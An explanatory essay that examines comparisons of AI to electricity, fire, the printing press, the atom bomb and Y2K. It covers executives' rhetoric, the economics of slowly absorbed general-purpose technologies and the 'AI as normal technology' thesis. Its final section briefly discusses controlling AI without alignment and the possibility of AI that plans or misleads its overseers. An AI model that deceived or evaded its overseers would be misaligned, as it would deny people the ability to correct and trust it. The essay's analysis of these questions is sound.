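# Comparing AI to electricity, fire, the printing press and Y2K

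## The comparisons and what they do in an argument about risk

In public debate, people often compare artificial intelligence (AI) to electricity, fire, the printing press, the atom bomb or the Industrial Revolution. They also compare worry about AI to earlier scares, such as the one over Y2K, a date-handling bug that many people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000. People who think the danger of an AI catastrophe is exaggerated tend to choose things that society has already absorbed, while those who take the danger seriously tend to choose nuclear weapons or pandemics. There is no record of past catastrophes from advanced AI, so both groups argue from the record of something else, and much of their disagreement is about which record to use.

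At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, asked in an opening statement what kind of innovation AI would turn out to be (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). It might resemble the printing press, which Hawley said spread knowledge and power widely and led to greater liberty. Or it might be "more like the atom bomb", a huge breakthrough with terrible consequences that persist. Hawley did not choose between them, and thought the choice was partly up to the people in the room.

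Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also brought up the printing press that morning, in his own opening statement rather than in reply to Hawley. "We think it can be a printing press moment," he said, adding that people would have to work together to make it one. He then suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. Later he named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for global rules. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an older remark in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thus used the printing press to express a conditional hope, while also drawing on a nuclear comparison.

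### How an analogy carries a conclusion

An analogy has a source, the familiar thing, and a target, the thing it is meant to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form of the argument: the source resembles the target in some known ways and has a further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and sometimes the support is very thin. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on an axis. He thought it not unreasonable to conclude that living creatures inhabit them.

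Reid's similarities were real, but a scheme that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse introduced in 1966 shows the weakness in his argument. It lists the features of the source in one column and those of the target in another. Horizontal relations are the resemblances across the columns, and vertical relations are the connections, often causal, among the features within a column. Reid had many horizontal relations but almost no vertical ones. He did not explain why having a moon or turning on an axis should produce life.

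The same check works on comparisons with AI. Suppose someone argues that AI, like electricity, will spread to every industry, and that society coped with electricity. Society probably coped because current follows well-understood laws, does nothing on its own initiative, and usually damages only one building at a time, rather than because every industry used it. If so, the reassurance depends on whether AI shares those properties, even if it spreads just as widely.

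People who hear a comparison usually don't stop to question it. Once they have lined up two cases, they fill in gaps in the new one from the old one, according to the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) calls the results candidate inferences and stresses that someone still has to check them against what is known about the new case. Gentner also reports that people tend to recall cases that look like the new one on the surface and often miss those that share its underlying structure. In a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino, participants had to write a persuasive analogy for a scenario that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. Y2K comes easily to mind in a discussion of AI because both involve computers and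 both filled the newspapers, but those similarities are little evidence that the two dangers work alike.

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes the scholar Yuen Foong Khong's account of historical analogy in politics. Khong held that people use past cases to understand a new situation, evaluate it and forecast how a course of action will turn out. Someone who accepts a comparison with a past case also accepts an expected outcome, and usually a policy to match.

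### Electricity and the atom bomb, worked through

People who compare AI to electricity expect that nearly every industry will use it, that it will keep getting cheaper and better, and that other inventions will build on it. Economists call such a technology a general-purpose technology. The comparison also implies an expected outcome. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes one in which capabilities improve steadily, institutions adapt, though slowly, and regulators catch up with harms such as bias, misinformation and accidents, which are serious but manageable. The policies that suit this outcome are the ordinary ones of standards, audits, liability law and help for workers whose tasks change.

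In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled *AI is Like…*, a catalogue of comparisons for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. The entry for AI as the new electricity, fire or internal combustion engine covers use across sectors, industrial effects, the relative value of capital and labour, and inequality. It doesn't mention catastrophe, so a policymaker who thinks only in these terms will worry about who gets the gains.

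Comparing AI to the atom bomb means treating it as a scientific breakthrough that has civilian and military uses, gives a large advantage to whichever state gets there first, and can kill on a vast scale. The expected outcome is a race between states, the spread of the weapon to more hands, and a standing danger that treaties and deterrence hold off but don't remove. The policies that follow are licences, inspections, control of key materials and an international agency. Maas's entry for AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons is accordingly about geopolitics, development races and proliferation.

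Senator Lindsey Graham moved from comparison to policy in a few sentences at the 2023 hearing. He said that the atom bomb had put a cloud over humanity but nuclear power might help with climate change, and that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. He then asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman said yes. Graham had changed the comparison along the way, using the bomb to convey danger but taking his policy from the power plant, a commercial product under domestic safety rules.

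*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from comparing AI with nuclear technology. Several propose an IAEA for AI, and several would have governments count and control advanced computer chips, a physical input, somewhat as they do uranium. The well-known objections are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the work, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful where the two cases differ. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and anyone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that without believing that AI is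 much like a bomb. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a source of ideas about treaties, but the plan's failure is not evidence about how likely AI is to kill anyone, so it does not help forecast that risk.

People who use the reassuring comparisons are often vague about which feature they mean. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, ask whether the printing press comparison is a claim about how widely information spreads, the upsetting of established authorities, or the speed of cultural change. Each version suggests a different lesson for government. They also separate consequences that follow from a technology's mechanism from those that depend on human choices. A press turns out thousands of identical copies whatever anyone decides, but splitting the Catholic Church also took translations into everyday languages and the protection of local princes. If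 the good results of printing or electricity depended on institutions that people built, then the comparison supports only a conditional forecast, that AI will go well if people do the equivalent work. Altman told the Senate something close to this.

### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which forecasters estimate how a new case will turn out. They take the share of those cases that ended in the outcome of interest as a starting estimate. Any new case belongs to many groups, and the choice among them largely determines the forecast. AI is a general-purpose technology, and no such technology has yet ended civilisation, so that class gives a starting estimate near zero. AI is also a subject of public alarm, and a class made up of alarms that came to nothing gives the same estimate. But AI is also a strategic asset that rival states are racing to acquire,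 and that class includes arms races and some narrow escapes. If the leading companies succeed in building systems more capable than people, the nearest precedent may be the arrival of humans among other large animals, which went badly for many of those animals.

The choice of comparison matters more when there are few past cases. *The Rorschach Test of New Nuclear Powers*, published in War on the Rocks, makes this point about North Korea. A new nuclear power has emerged at most 13 times, too few for statistics to help much, so analysts choose an analogy that suits their own experience and expertise, and the analogy drives their conclusions. The arrival of an AI more capable than people has no precedent.

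Makrehchi compares AI with three classes of technology in a single paper, and the expected risks change with each comparison. If AI is like nuclear technology, its failures could be irreversible, and the remedies include outside audits and export controls. If it is like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring long-run growth with painful shocks along the way, and the remedies include retraining and wage insurance. If it is like personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, it is another wave in which a few producers dominate while access gets cheap and privacy erodes. Makrehchi thinks all three comparisons hold at once, and that AI's typical effects are predictable while its rare, extreme ones may not be.

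Altman and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had this sort of dispute about jobs at the hearing. Altman described the history of technology as one long revolution in which machines took over tasks and people moved on to more satisfying work, and expected that to continue. Marcus agreed that new professions had always appeared, but said that "past performance history is not a guarantee of the future" and that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, would in the long run replace a large fraction of human jobs. They needed to argue about why new jobs had kept appearing, because more history would not have settled the dispute. If the reason was that people could always do something valuable that machines could not, the record is a good guide only as long as that stays true.

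### The reassuring comparisons and their rivals

Four reassuring comparisons are common. Technology executives and engineers favour electricity and fire. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI teams at Google and Baidu, gave a 2017 talk titled "Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI more profound than electricity or fire. The printing press appeals to politicians and to people who write about culture, because it too changed who could produce and obtain information. Critics of AI regulation often point to past technology panics, such as those over novels, comic books and video games, and see fear of AI as the next one. Y2K is popular with people who remember the dire predictions and the quiet New Year that followed, although engineers who spent the late 1990s repairing the software tend to draw a different lesson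 from it.

Comparisons to electricity, fire and the printing press are about AI itself, so a critic of the electricity comparison has to discuss what AI can do. Y2K and past technology panics are mostly compared with the *fear* of AI. To criticize the panic comparison, someone has to ask whether people who fear AI have better reasons than people who feared comic books did, and facts about the technology are relevant only if they help answer that question.

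The main rivals to these comparisons are catastrophic ones, above all with nuclear weapons and pandemics. LawAI's catalogue of AI comparisons has 55 entries, ranging from "autocomplete on steroids" to "god-like AI". Maas sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has. Electricity and nuclear weapons both fall under use, so two people can agree on how a system works and still choose opposite comparisons. Maas suggests asking what a comparison emphasizes, what it hides, and what other comparison the speaker could have chosen, but does not try to pick the correct one.

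By late 2025 Making Science Public (2025), a blog about the language of science, found that dozens of papers on AI metaphors had appeared in little more than a year. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, built a general vocabulary for the subject by grouping 685 metaphors from a linguistic database into themes and checking them against 82 earlier studies, which yielded 49 frames. Stone starts from the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson's idea that a metaphor highlights some features of a thing and hides others. Calling AI development a race, for example, stresses speed at the expense of safety.

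### Important, familiar, safe

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that AI is important, meaning its effects will be very large. The second is that AI is familiar, meaning it will follow a course known from earlier cases. The third is that AI is safe, meaning its harms will stay limited enough for people to put right. "AI is the new electricity" is a claim that AI is important. It also suggests that AI is familiar, and many listeners conclude that it is safe, though nobody has argued for that.

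The senators and witnesses of 2023 also mixed claims about AI's familiarity with claims about its importance. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the subcommittee that AI was at its core just a tool, a claim of familiarity, and concluded that Congress should regulate particular uses and did not need a new agency. Graham could not see how anyone could say that about "the most transformative technology maybe ever", a claim of importance. The two claims are compatible, since the steam engine was both a tool and transformative. Senator Richard Durbin came closer to the disputed point, familiarity, when he asked whether AI was a quantitative or a qualitative change in technology.

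The printing press and the atom bomb, Hawley's two examples, both changed the world, so a technology's importance doesn't show whether it is safe. Its resemblance to past upheavals doesn't show this either. Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularity, no break after which the old rules stopped applying for good, and supports this with a table of upheavals that existing institutions eventually absorbed. The table includes the printing press and the internet. It also includes the Black Death, on the grounds that it did not permanently alter systems of government, even though it killed at least a third of the people in Europe.

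## "More profound than fire or electricity": what AI executives say and mean

Sundar Pichai has been telling audiences since January 2018 that AI is more profound than fire or electricity. He was talking partly about danger when he first said it, though people tend to repeat the remark as a boast or a promise.

In an onstage interview in San Francisco for the news site Recode and the television channel MSNBC, technology journalist Kara Swisher asked Pichai what Google was doing in AI. He said AI was "just making computers more intelligent" and that people already used it when Google translated a sentence or found their photos of people hugging. "We don't take just a very positive view of AI," he added, according to the business news site Vator. He then called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire".

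According to the technology site Gizmodo, Swisher objected that fire was pretty good, and Pichai replied, "Well, it kills people, too." He said people had learned to harness fire, but "we had to overcome its downsides, too", and so AI was really important "but we have to be concerned about it". Android Authority's early report, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018), took the comparison to mean that AI is useful but dangerous.

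### How the remark changed

Pichai made the comparison again on 24 January 2018, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, two days before MSNBC broadcast the interview. CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) quotes him as calling AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and "more profound than electricity or fire". This time he left out the "I don't know" and the point that fire kills people. He said more generally that anyone working with technology must learn to harness the benefits while minimizing the downsides. He also called the risks important and said that countries would have to agree to demilitarize AI. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) opens by reporting him as saying that AI "will save us not destroy us", but nothing it quotes from him goes that far.

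TechRadar confused the two occasions in 2026, when it made the Davos wording its quote of the day and attributed it to the MSNBC event. Its readers therefore got the version without the deaths, although Pichai had mentioned them at the MSNBC event.

Pichai was back in Davos on 22 January 2020, and Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) quotes him as calling AI "more profound than fire or electricity", this time with fire first. Verdict reports that he added "or any of the other bigger things we have worked on", and that he had argued in the *Financial Times* that week for regulating AI.

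Amol Rajan of the BBC interviewed Sundar Pichai in July 2021. The BBC's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns of threats to internet freedom* reports that he called AI "the most profound technology that humanity will ever develop and work on". He said it was like fire, electricity or the internet, "but I think even more profound". In a longer extract from the podcast of the interview, which Gizmodo printed, he again added the condition that people must develop AI in a way that harnesses it for society's benefit. He also compared AI with climate change, because no country could make itself safe alone.

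The 2023 version came from an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, which aired on 16 April. Fortune (2023) quotes Pichai as saying that AI was "more profound than fire or electricity or anything that we've done in the past", because it "gets to the essence of what intelligence is, what humanity is". The line does not appear in the transcript of the main broadcast, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, although the correspondent, Scott Pelley, opened by suggesting that people might look back on this moment as transforming civilization the way fire, agriculture and electricity had.

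Pichai was more modest at the Paris summit in February 2025. He said AI would be "the most profound shift of our lifetimes", bigger than personal computing or mobile phones, in a speech published as Google's *The AI Action Summit*. A few months later, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI might be the greatest productivity multiplier in history, and Pichai returned to his earlier claim. "I have to back myself," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. "I still think that's the case." He recalled saying in 2017 or 2018 that AI was the most profound technology humanity would ever work on, but he had told Swisher only that it was one of the most important things humanity was working on. The version he remembered is closer to what he told the BBC in 2021. It is much bolder than what he told Swisher because it ranks AI above future inventions too.

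In a February 2026 speech at a summit in New Delhi, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) described AI only in superlatives. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that by November he was calling AI "the most consequential technology ever" on another podcast.

### The new electricity, sold by the unit

Andrew Ng's slogan that AI is the new electricity refers to how many industries AI will affect. In a 2017 talk at Stanford's business school, Ng said that electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier and that it was hard to think of an industry AI would not transform within several years. He was advising managers and did not compare AI to fire.

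Other executives have since compared AI to electricity as a service rather than as an invention. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a trade show in Taipei in May 2025 that AI was now infrastructure, like the internet and electricity, and that it needed factories. He meant data centres, whose operators buy Nvidia's chips. The next month Sam Altman wrote in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. The phrase goes back to 1954, when Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter, but household electricity is still metered.

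Pichai has also compared AI to electricity as a service. Fridman asked him how Google decides what artists may do with Veo, its video generator. Outsiders use such models through an interface, and Pichai replied that he almost thought of this interface as infrastructure. When you provide people with electricity, he said, "you're not thinking about the use cases on top of it". He immediately added that society would have to decide what was acceptable.

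The comparison here is about responsibility. A power company is not responsible for what its customers plug in, and an AI company that resembles one might not be responsible for how its product is used. But power companies are excused because current is the same whatever it powers, and because other people make and test the appliances. A company that trains a video model has considerable control over what the model will produce. Executives who like the comparison also seldom mention that in many countries the state controls what an electricity supplier may charge and requires it to serve everyone.

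### What the listener supplies

Taken literally, these statements are about how much AI will change and how widely. "AI will impact everything," Pichai told CBS, and Fortune (2026) reported from New Delhi that he expected "every sector, every workflow, to be transformed". He also treats its arrival as certain. He told CBS it was clear that, over ten years, there would be "some form of very capable intelligence" and that society would need to adapt. That makes AI sound beyond anyone's control, yet he also told Fridman that each year he and his colleagues decide to put ten times more computing power into the work and ask whether they will see progress. They could decide otherwise, though perhaps not for long while rivals are also scaling up.

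None of this is a claim that AI will be good for people. To make that point, Pichai usually talks about his family's first telephone. The family waited five years for it in Chennai, and before it came he would travel two hours to a hospital for blood test results and sometimes be told they weren't ready. He mentioned the phone at Davos in 2018, on CBS in 2023, and in both Paris and the Fridman interview in 2025. There is no reason to doubt the story, but the only problem it describes is not having a phone. An audience that hears about fire and the telephone in the same interview may conclude that AI will be as big a change as fire and as benign as the telephone in the story.

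The word "harness" suggests that AI will become safe. Saying that people *learned* to harness fire makes the learning sound finished, but fires still kill people every year, and much of what people know about preventing them came from earlier fires. Ng's slogan doesn't mention learning at all. Someone who hears "electricity" today probably thinks of a wall socket, which reflects more than a century of work on wiring rules and safety devices. The electricity of the 1880s, which was much more frightening, would be a fairer comparison for a new technology.

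### Belief and salesmanship

The evidence that Pichai means it is strong. He said it almost five years before ChatGPT, when the idea earned him ridicule, and he has kept saying it. He has also considered how he might be wrong. With Fridman, he raised the possibility of recency bias, which leads sports fans to call whoever they are watching the greatest player ever, and recalled that after having surgery he had felt anaesthesia must be the greatest invention of all. He then argued that although electricity and the internet also affected nearly everything, AI is improving very fast with no clear ceiling, can contribute to its own improvement, and speeds up the making of other things. The last reason is the best, because if AI systems do a large share of future inventing, the effects of AI include the effects of whatever they invent, and ranking it above electricity is no longer silly.

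Gizmodo called Pichai's 2018 remark absurd and arrogant, and pointed out that the servers AI runs on need electricity. That standard is too strict, because nearly every later technology depends on fire at some stage and so could never outrank it. Gizmodo also said Pichai sounded ridiculous claiming to be mindful of the dangers while his own company worked to build faster and smarter AI.

Others have heard salesmanship, and Pichai's remarks came when Google had commercial reasons to promote AI. When he went on CBS in 2023, Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its search engine and Google had rushed out its own, Bard. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) described Google as a press-shy company that was very worried and had gone on a public relations offensive. In New Delhi in 2026, Pichai was defending the industry's spending on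 AI against fears of a bubble, and that spending is easier to justify if AI is a greater technology than electricity.

Pichai can profit from the line and still believe it, and having a motive to say it does not make it false. Gizmodo made a more damaging criticism in 2021, that he never defines AI. In 2018 the term covered software that finds pictures of people hugging, and by 2023 it covered something that gets to the essence of humanity. Using the first kind without harm is very little evidence that the second is safe.

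### Greater than fire, manageable like fire

The word "more" makes the remark less reassuring. If AI is more profound than fire, the way people learned to live with fire may not be much of a guide to living with AI, and the downsides could be larger too. Pichai's own reasons for the ranking add to this concern because they rest on qualities, such as AI's ability to help design better AI, for which the history of the older technologies offers no precedent.

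Some executives have explicitly warned of catastrophe. In May 2023 Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Six weeks earlier, on the same CBS programme as Pichai, Pelley had asked whether change would outrun people's ability to adapt. Hassabis said that humans were "an infinitely adaptable species" and would adjust to AI as they had to smartphones. Viewers heard this comparison without the warning about extinction. The two statements can both be true, because adaptability helps only with changes that people live through.

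Google usually combines its hopes and warnings about AI by calling for regulation. Pichai wrote in 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at the company, used nearly the same words in October 2026. Manyika also said that people must take existential risks seriously and that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than the management of its risks, according to *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026). On this view, AI's importance justifies caution as well as investment, and its safety depends on what governments and companies do.

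Fridman put the chance that AI destroys human civilization at about 10% and asked for Pichai's figure. Pichai offered no number, but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" and that he was optimistic anyway. He said it is very hard to get all of humanity to work together, but if the danger really is high, at some point everyone will want to prevent it and will make more progress on doing so. He called this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk.

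For that to work, people have to recognise the danger in time to act and agree on what to do. Pichai himself had told CBS that institutions seemed to adapt more slowly than the technology was advancing. His comparison with climate change is not reassuring either, since decades of wide agreement that the problem is serious have not stopped the warming.

The argument also depends on people being worried. Pichai told CBS he was optimistic partly because more people had started worrying about AI, and earlier in its life, than about any other technology he had seen. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, was also an optimist, and CNN's 2018 report said his view was similar to Pichai's. But he objected to the kind of worry that Pichai found encouraging, and CNN quoted him calling people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" pretty irresponsible.

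## AI as a general-purpose technology that society absorbs slowly

Economists compared computers to electricity long before Ng or Pichai compared AI to it. They argued that such technologies change almost every industry, but only after people have rebuilt their workplaces around them, which can take decades. This is the most serious form of the electricity comparison because it gives a reason to expect that society will have time to adjust to AI.

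Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. Such a technology is widely used, improves steadily and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. They describe these technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions", in a passage quoted at length in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). Electric motors, for example, cut energy bills but also let engineers design better factories. Society absorbs these technologies slowly because much of their value depends on inventions that other people have yet to make.

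AI has a good claim to all three marks, but having them doesn't prove much. Other economists have put waterwheels, lasers and the factory system on their lists of general-purpose technologies, and David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The marks also don't indicate whether a technology is dangerous. The case for reassurance has to come from how people absorbed these technologies in the past, and the example economists know best is factory electricity.

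### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. The economic historian Paul David argued in a paper that year, "The Dynamo and the Computer", that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. As History News Network retells it, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

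*From Shafts to Wires*, by the energy analyst Warren Devine (1983), describes a typical factory around 1880. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts down to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

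When manufacturers began using electricity around 1883, they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that drove their machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Printers and cloth makers liked the clean, steady power, and a firm that needed only a little power often found a motor cheaper than a small steam engine. But the owner of a large plant with a good steam engine had little to gain from switching.

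In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could shut down one department without stopping the others, and coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. Fuel for power was usually only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

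The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine and got rid of the shafts. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and roofs could be lighter and have skylights because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafting. When a motor failed, only one machine stopped. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as the shafts and belts.

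Electrification changed factory work as well as factory buildings. David and Wright argue that individual motors gave workers more room to specialise and use their own judgment, and that employers placed more value on reliable, long-serving staff because an electrified plant was easier to disrupt. Firms had to train workers for these changes and hire them on different terms.

The power shares and productivity figures in the table come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The shares are percentages of the total capacity for driving machinery in US factories, and both productivity indexes equal 100 in 1879.

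| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of capacity rose from 5% to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28%. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, also began to rise in that decade.

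The shares somewhat exaggerate how far electricity had replaced steam. In 1909 nearly two thirds of the motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, mostly with steam engines. The 1929 figure is high partly because each individual motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load. Equipping a set of machines this way often took five to seven times the capacity of a single shared motor.

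### Why it took so long

Some engineers understood the advantages of individual motors by 1901, but these did not become the usual way to drive machinery until the 1920s. David and Wright attributed most of the delay to buildings and equipment that still worked. An owner would have lost money by scrapping a sound steam-powered factory, so the new layouts mostly had to wait for new factories. Machine tools also needed redesigning, and a 1928 textbook described building the motor into the tool as only a trend. Utility power became much cheaper only after about 1914. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending shared motors for many uses.

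Electricity was also not the only cause of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests causes that affected all of manufacturing, but higher wages were such a cause too. The best evidence for electricity's part is that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more.

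It would be a mistake to assume that AI will also take forty years, because electricity's delay depended on how long factories lasted, the regulation of utilities, a war and two immigration laws. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the paper, David warned that the analogy would have many limitations if taken very literally. The more general lesson is that the biggest gains came from reorganising work around the technology, and that people who already had a working arrangement were slow to do so.

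### How progress can look like decline

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that the gains also appear late because of how statisticians count them. A firm adopting a general-purpose technology has to spend time and money on new procedures, training and software. These are investments, just as a new building is, but national accounts largely omit them because they are intangible.

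Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Statisticians see the same number of workers making less, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten were producing something valuable. The next year everyone returns to production and the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, which is also misleading, because part of the extra output is the return on an investment that nobody recorded.

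In a whole economy the two errors overlap. Leaving out new intangible investment makes productivity growth look too low, and leaving out the intangible capital that firms already use makes it look too high. The size of each error depends on how fast the missing item is growing and how large a part it plays in the economy. At first the stock of intangible capital is small and earns little, so the missing investment matters more and official figures understate growth. Later the stock is large and investment in it slows, so the figures overstate growth. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, somewhat like the letter J. When the economists corrected US figures for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software, the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official one.

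The delay David described was real, because factories that had not reorganised gained little. The J-curve describes a delay in measuring gains, which can add to the real delay. Together they explain why disappointing productivity figures in the early years of AI would be poor evidence that it is unimportant. However, a technology that is going to fail can produce the same figures, because firms may spend years reorganising around something that never proves useful. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak figures therefore needs separate evidence that the spending is creating something useful.

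### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view of AI, including its dangers, on this history. They consider AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and say people should not think of it as a separate species or a potential superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They present this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

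The prediction is that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. It rests on separating four things that people often run together when they talk about AI progress:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and of the capabilities they bring.
- Innovation is turning those capabilities into products that people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in.
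- Adoption is the decision by people and firms to use the products, and their learning how to use them well.
- Adaptation is the reorganisation of firms, professions and laws around the technology, as when factory owners moved from shafts to individual motors.

Invention, product development, adoption and adaptation each have their own speed limits. Narayanan lists some of them in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers crowd around the same few ideas, which slows invention. The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably slows product development. Adoption takes time because users have to learn and, in risky settings, be careful. Adaptation is the slowest because it usually needs many people to act together. US air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

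On this view, faster invention does little to speed up the later stages, so quick progress in the laboratory can accompany slow change outside it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were puzzled that readers warmed to their thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people that summer. They had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving, and they wrote that a breakthrough the next day should not count against their thesis either. A quick reorganisation of work would count against it. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, that adaptation had not really begun even in software engineering, where programmers had been unusually quick to take up AI.

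He also used the factory story to argue against the idea that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will be drop-in replacements for workers. He told the audience that factory owners had tried electricity as a drop-in replacement for steam and that it "did not work". Devine's history gives a more favorable account of those early motors. They didn't bring the large gains, but they did the steam engines' job, often well enough that owners saw no need for further changes. A shoe factory in Maine was still driving its shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

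The comparison between motors and AI agents has a more serious problem. A motor that replaced a steam engine still had to drive shafts and belts designed for steam. Offices are already designed for people, so an AI that could do everything a remote employee does might fit in as easily as a new hire. The factory comparison therefore applies best to AI that does part of a job and leaves people to reorganize the rest.

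Narayanan's evidence suggests that AI is still mostly a technology that society absorbs slowly. When his team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, but if it might fail at any of them, someone has to check everything. Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and that deciding what to build and answering for the result have not become quicker. These findings are about particular systems, though, and he hopes that reliability will keep improving. If it does, unreliability will slow AI's adoption less.

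### Where the danger comes in

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise from its deployment rather than its development. Companies, customers, courts and regulators make a long series of decisions before a new capability affects society, and people can step in at each one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the speed of development matters less than what happens at deployment.

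But deployment can begin earlier than this suggests. A company can connect a model to the internet for a test, or use it in its own research, before any customer or regulator has had a say.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control as AI improves, with more and more human work consisting of directing and checking AI systems. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides what to lift and leaves the lifting to the machine. Many AI safety researchers think control depends on alignment, meaning that an AI's goals match what people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without alignment, for example by limiting what a system can reach and being able to stop it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

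The history of electricity gives little support to this part of the thesis. Factory owners never had to control a motor that could plan or mislead them, so their experience is not evidence about whether that is hard. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely different, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

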